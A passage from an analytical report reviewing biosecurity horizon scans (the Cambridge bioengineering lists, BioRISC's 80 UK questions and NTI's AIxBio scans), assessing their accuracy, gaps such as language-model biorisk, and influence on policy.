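Neither list includes the use of general-purpose language models, through chatbots, to answer questions about biology and help when an experiment goes wrong. This is now a central concern in biosecurity. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) puts these models first in its chapter on prevention, ahead of specialised biological tools. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

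The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable at which some experts stressed that language models may lower barriers for many people, and others that biological design tools may extend what skilled people can do. The Cambridge scans anticipated the second concern well but only partly anticipated the first, because the 2017 group expected AI to reduce the need for specialist skill through automated labs rather than through conversation with language models.

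The more help a chatbot gives, the more serious the omission is. Sundaram notes that some assessments of language models are alarming, while others find them roughly comparable to an internet search. She doubts that written instructions alone would be enough to make a usable weapon. The reassuring assessments may already be out of date, though. One participant at the roundtable pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. Such results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

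The participants understandably missed this. When they met in October 2019, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which could write a plausible paragraph but couldn't give useful laboratory advice. ChatGPT appeared three years later.

The other large gap was extreme harm by small malicious groups, which the 2017 group deliberately left out as too well known. Novelty counted towards each issue's score, so a familiar danger could rank below a less serious one that few people had heard of. The workshop organisers reinforced this by showing participants each issue's novelty figure.

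A well-known danger could still be included if someone identified a new form of it. Wintle and colleagues admit that information security was "arguably a well-recognised threat", but justify including it because automated labs and digital DNA had created new ways to cause harm. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that helps an untrained person cause harm would have been a strong candidate, because it offers a new route to a danger too familiar to list by itself.

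The scans are about three years apart, so they can easily miss an issue that emerges quickly. Language models went from obscure to famous in the few months after November 2022. An issue like that can be too speculative for one scan and too well known for the next, so it never gets listed, even if every participant judges it correctly at the time.

Requiring issues to be plausible also created gaps. In 2017 the group dropped two topics as too improbable, too difficult or too far off. One was engineering neural cells to connect better with computers, and the other was xenobiology, the attempt to build life with an unfamiliar chemistry. Three years later, the list included neuronal probes that can fuse with living neurons, with a timescale of five to ten years. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that one form of xenobiology, "mirror" bacteria made from reversed versions of life's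 usual molecules, could pose an unprecedented risk, and recommended that nobody create them. They thought such bacteria were probably at least a decade away, so a scan that looks up to twenty years ahead might reasonably have included them.

### How good was the timing?

The clearest error was about pandemics. In 2017 Wintle and colleagues placed platform technologies, which developers can quickly adapt from one disease to another, more than ten years away. Kemp and colleagues noted that by May 2020 many of the Covid-19 vaccine candidates under evaluation came from platforms built for diseases such as influenza, SARS and Ebola. By the end of that year people were receiving the first authorised vaccines. But Wintle and colleagues were right to warn that economic and political barriers might keep the products from people who needed them, as poorer countries waited much longer for vaccines.

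The 2017 scan listed human genome editing as an issue for the next five years. Barely a year later, in November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. (Kemp and colleagues give the date as late 2019, and a 2024 reprint of their paper corrects it.) In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease and the first medicine based on the editing tool CRISPR. The 2017 entry covers both embryo editing and treatments like Casgevy, so readers could count it as having come true either one year or six years after publication.

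Pig organ transplants also progressed faster at first than the 2020 group expected. It had put them more than ten years away. In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland gave a living patient a heart from a gene-edited pig, and in March 2024 surgeons in Boston did the same with a kidney. Both patients died within about two months, although the Boston hospital said it had no indication that the transplant caused its patient's death. US regulators cleared the first formal trials of pig kidneys in 2025. Judged by the first transplant, the scan was wrong by at least eight years, but ten years could still be too optimistic for pig organs to make a real difference to waiting lists.

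Plant-made vaccines, by contrast, have fallen behind expectations. The idea looked promising in 2017 because the Canadian company Medicago had already met a US military challenge to make ten million doses of influenza vaccine within a month, using a relative of tobacco. Canada approved Medicago's Covid-19 vaccine in February 2022, but Medicago's owner shut the company down a year later. Edible versions face further obstacles, including digestion, which can destroy a vaccine before it works, and the need to grow engineered plants outdoors if production expands. The 2017 list put plant-made vaccines five to ten years away, and the 2020 list gave the same range for edible ones, so the expected date for this family of vaccines slipped by about three years.

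Calculating a success rate from cases like these would first require deciding what the time periods mean. Wintle and colleagues call "relevance" a "subjective and fuzzy measure", and define it as how directly, and therefore how soon, an issue could measurably interact with risks to society. They put some issues in the last period because the effects would be indirect, coming through platforms, markets or infrastructure. "Over ten years" can therefore mean that a technology is far off, or that it is close but will affect society indirectly. That ambiguity may partly excuse the entry on pandemic platforms, but it also makes the entry very hard to prove wrong.

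Neither group gave probabilities, so no one can check whether they were overconfident. A reviewer for the 2020 paper asked which of the 2017 issues had come into effect, and Kemp and colleagues replied that a comprehensive answer would need its own method and its own article. They instead mentioned four that had become more prominent: genome editing, military funding, pandemic platforms and enhanced photosynthesis. On the last of these, a 2018 study had reported about 20% more plant growth in the field. Kemp and colleagues were looking for issues that had advanced and did not count those that had stood still, so all four are successes of a sort.

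They also suggested pairing future scans with systematic reviews of accuracy. Nobody appears to have published one for either list. For a fair review, people who had not taken part in the scans would need to define what counts as arrival for all forty entries before looking up what happened. The review could also cover the 63 issues the 2020 group considered and rejected. If those turned out to matter as often as the chosen ones, the voting would have added little.

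## How has BioRISC continued the work, and who scans AI and biology now?

Kemp and colleagues planned to repeat the bioengineering scan every three years, which would have meant a third list in about 2023 and a fourth in 2026. Neither seems to have appeared, and BioRISC does not seem to have published a scan devoted to AI. It instead produced a research agenda, some studies of how to deal with known problems, and advice to the UK government, nearly all of it by 2022. The most regular scans of AI and biology now come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

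### Eighty questions for UK biological security

The workshop for *80 questions for UK biological security* took place on 17 July 2019, the day after BioRISC's launch and three months before the workshop for the 2020 scan. Kemp and colleagues published the result in January 2021. They wanted to fill a gap in the UK government's 2018 strategy, which had stressed that biosecurity needs good science but had not identified which research to do.

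A panel of six, including Sutherland and Rhodes, invited 59 experts, of whom 41 agreed to take part. The 2017 scan had included no policymakers, but this group had members from five government bodies. The government members could say which questions mattered to policy, while the researchers removed those that somebody had already answered. Each participant submitted between 5 and 25 questions after consulting colleagues. Together they consulted 168 other people, 60 of whom contributed questions directly, and the organisers merged the results into 450 questions in six categories.

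Thirty-two participants then voted anonymously, picking the best 10% of the questions in each category they knew enough about. Seven people voted in only one category and eight voted in all six. Those eight cast 48 of the 103 category ballots, or nearly half (the paper does not give this count), so the ranking that went to the workshop gave more weight to people who considered themselves generalists.

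At the workshop, 35 participants sorted the surviving questions into 80 gold, 47 silver and 46 bronze, according to how likely each seemed to make the final list. In the closing session, the whole group demoted eleven gold questions and promoted eight silver and three bronze ones, so the gold total stayed at 80. Before that session, they had worked by consensus in groups led by members of the panel that had chosen the participants. This probably left them more open to influence from a confident colleague than participants in the horizon scans, who all rescored the issues in private.

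| Category | Questions | An example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Bioengineering | 6 | What analysis would show the full range of cyber-biosecurity problems? |
| Communication and behaviour | 11 | How does the public's view of biological risks compare with the experts'? |
| Disease threats | 18 | If the UK needed to quarantine people, how could it get them to comply? |
| Governance and policy | 17 | How well do government departments coordinate on the strategy? |
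| Invasive species | 15 | How successful has horizon scanning been at predicting invasive species? |
| Securing against misuse | 13 | How does tacit knowledge affect who could misuse biology? |

The University of Cambridge introduced Kemp's article *Prepare and plan a biosecure future* (2021) as findings from a series of "horizon scans", a label that covers both the 80 questions and the 2020 list. Kemp describes the two separately, and an important difference is that novelty did not count in choosing the 80 questions. Participants wanted answerable questions that would make the most difference to UK biosecurity. Four of the 80 are about influenza, for example, although an influenza pandemic had regularly topped the government's register of risks.

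Some of the questions do not fit the organisers' own rules well. Participants were supposed to choose questions with factual answers, but one asks what principles the UK should adopt towards newly created species, which depends heavily on people's values. Another reads, in full, "How do we manage 'information hazards'?" (knowledge that could help somebody cause harm), and it is hard to imagine a study that would settle it. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that people in such exercises tend to prefer general questions, that nobody in the group specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance, and that the group had no devil's advocates.

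Besides cyber-biosecurity and new species, the six bioengineering questions cover threats from custom-made DNA, the risks and benefits of new genetic codes, the routes by which an engineered organism could enter the UK, and import and export rules for synthetic biology. None of the 80 questions mentions AI. The closest are one about using "new biological, computational and hardware technologies" at the border and one about assessing the potential for misuse when technologies intersect. The question on tacit knowledge is probably the most relevant now, because the argument over chatbots is largely about whether they can make up for a user's lack of practical skill.

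### Solution scans, fault trees and evidence

BioRISC uses its other methods for problems already identified. In March 2020 the BioRISC team and researchers from 13 other institutions ran a solution scan for Covid-19, collecting options for slowing its spread while letting some normal life continue. The next month they started a similar review of how to prevent epidemics that begin in animals.

A fault tree starts from a failure, such as a foreign species becoming established in British rivers, and branches back through the events that could lead to it. According to preliminary results reported by St Catharine's College, the most effective way to deal with aquatic invasive species in the UK is to stop them arriving, and the next most effective is to act soon after they do. The same method would suit cloud labs, where a harmful order has to get past several people and checks.

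As part of their work on evidence synthesis, BioRISC researchers extracted data from more than 200 publications on controlling ten major invasive plants. They also built an online tool that lets users run their own analysis, for instance using only trials from their own country. Like most of BioRISC's work outside the 2020 scan and the 80 questions, this had little to do with bioengineering.

### Advice to government, and what came of it

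In March 2022, while the UK government was revising its biological security strategy, Hobson and colleagues proposed a national coordinating body to track new technology, bring academics and civil society into policymaking, and improve biosecurity education for scientists. They wanted regular horizon scanning to be one of its core activities, and mentioned 26 scans that they and their colleagues had already run. They hardly mention AI, except in a list of fields quoted from a World Health Organization draft.

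The UK government published its new strategy in June 2023. *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) says that the government had set up a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office and an advisory panel of people from industry, universities and think tanks. The panel meets every three months, and the government intended to use it for horizon scanning. Both resemble what Hobson and colleagues had asked for. But they acknowledge that a parliamentary committee and a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had already recommended a national centre for biosecurity, so officials could easily have arrived at the same arrangements without reading the submission.

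According to St Catharine's College, the Irish government drew on BioRISC's Covid-19 solution scan when planning for the period after lockdown. This is the best evidence that a government has used BioRISC's work, but it is the college's account of its own project and does not say which measures came from the scan.

Other examples show only that people in government had noticed BioRISC. In May 2019, before BioRISC had formally launched, a minister told the House of Lords that the environment department was "fully engaged" with the project, according to St Catharine's College. In a working paper for a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States mentioned an article that BioRISC had supported on experimenting with different forms of biosecurity governance. In *Predicting and responding to future biosecurity threats to the UK* (2022), the University of Cambridge says that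 BioRISC provides information to help the government plan, but does not name a policy that changed as a result.

British policy has since focused much more on AI. In its next progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the government warned that attackers might corrupt the biological data used to train AI models or tamper with the hardware in automated labs, and called for "proactive horizon scanning". In October 2026 it was about to announce £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, according to pharmaphorum's *UK puts £100m into "world-first" AI biosecurity facility* (2026).

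### The missing third scan

The latest dated work on BioRISC's project page is from 2021, and no publication from 2023 to 2026 seems to carry its name. Its members may have continued under other affiliations, as Sutherland has. In the 2026 conservation scan, the seventeenth in that series, Sutherland and colleagues had 26 panellists choose 15 issues from a list of 96. The 15 included low-power AI chips and very small machine learning models, which could make wildlife monitoring much easier, and the unknown effects of mirror biomolecules.

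Sutherland has also applied the method to AI itself, though again for conservation. He is the last-named author of a paper by Reynolds, Beery and colleagues, *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, for which a panel of 27 settled on 21 ideas, ranging from better tools for managing conflict between people and wildlife to AI systems that advise policymakers (UArctic, 2024). So the method still attracts experts and can be applied to AI, but nobody in Cambridge appears to have used it on AI and biosecurity.

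### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's scans

NTI now scans the overlap between AI and the life sciences ("AIxBio"), using a different method. In *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, it promises a new scan every six months. For each, an author reviews the literature and company announcements, consults about 10 to 20 experts, some of them from previous rounds, and gets comments on the draft from a working group. Nikki Teran, who runs the firm Emerging Technology Solutions, wrote the first two. A third would be due around the end of 2026, but does not seem to have come out yet.

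The first scan, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, appeared in March 2026. It drew on 21 experts consulted in late 2025 and aimed to look three years ahead. It started with language models, a subject both Cambridge lists had missed. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were beating expert virologists on written questions in the experts' own specialities, and several companies had concluded that their models, without safeguards, might help a novice make a biological weapon. Specialised biological tools were also improving quickly, but a shortage of good data limited them, especially for little-studied organisms.

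Teran expected AI agents (language models that can use tools and work through a task in steps) to get much better at analysing biological data within 6 to 18 months. Within two to five years, they would probably plan and run experiments at least as well as human experts. Fully automated labs would also remove a safeguard, the trained person at the bench who might notice that an experiment looks dangerous. This extends the 2020 worry about cloud labs to labs with no staff to ask what an experiment is for.

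For the second scan, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), experts described the preceding months as a period of refinement, with no fundamental shifts. Cloud labs could automate particular workflows but not the full range of a human researcher's work. Companies were building their best tools on private data, which may keep the tools away from some bad actors but makes it harder for outsiders to know what the tools can do. In a commentary, Teran (2026) summarised new studies of whether AI helps people do real biological work. In these studies, AI did not yet help novices much with hands-on laboratory tasks, but it helped a good deal with computational biology.

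This scan was out of date almost immediately, which shows that even six months can be too long between scans in this part of the field. Teran stopped collecting material at the beginning of April, and later that month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Teran added a section on them titled "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities", which doesn't fit well with the steady refinement described earlier. Some experts had also noticed a pause in connecting language models to outside biological tools. But on 16 April OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology that can connect to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

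### What interviews gain and lose

Teran can return to a subject twice a year and can include subjects that experts already know about, which is how language models came to be included. Much of the content would not belong in a horizon scan under the Cambridge definition, and the result is closer to a regular briefing with some predictions.

Interviews also let readers see disagreements that a Cambridge scan would have hidden in an average z-score. Some of Teran's experts thought AI models trained on genomes were revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. They also disagreed about whether biology needed better data or just better algorithms to make sense of the data it already had.

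But readers have to rely on Teran's account of what the group thought, in which "some experts" could mean two people or ten. There is no long list, no scores and no record of what Teran considered and left out, so readers can't check the selection as they can with the 2020 data. That matters more because NTI has campaigned for years for mandatory screening of DNA orders, and Teran names a US Senate bill to require it as the most significant policy development of the period. That judgement may well be right, but an anonymous vote would have made it more convincing.

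The predictions are also hard to test. In the second scan Teran concludes that the trajectory from the first "continues largely as expected", but expectations such as "significant improvements" would fit almost any year of recent progress. Whether the Senate bill will advance within 18 months would make a good forecasting question, and each expert could have given a probability in a few minutes, but Teran says only that it is unclear.

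Other groups still score topics but have changed parts of the design. In *Emerging advances in biosecurity to underpin human, animal, plant, and ecosystem health* (Hulme, Beggs and colleagues, 2023), 13 specialists in New Zealand gave each topic separate marks from 1 to 5 for scope, impact and novelty, which avoids the ambiguity of a single suitability score.

In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, and diverging threats*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) combined interviews with scoring in a Delphi study of biological weapons. They consulted 13 experts through interviews, two rounds of surveys and two workshops. Because they expected conflicting views, they accepted "tendential consensus", their term for a shared view that falls short of unanimity. The group agreed on raising awareness, better training and monitoring, more flexible governance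 and stronger treaties. Few people in biosecurity would object to any of these, and looking for agreement commonly produces such uncontroversial proposals.

*Biological AI models* (2026), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, relies less on opinion. It compiles a dataset of 480 models and examines what they can do, what computing they need and how ready they are for practical use. Other researchers can check a dataset like this entry by entry, but it can only include models that already exist.
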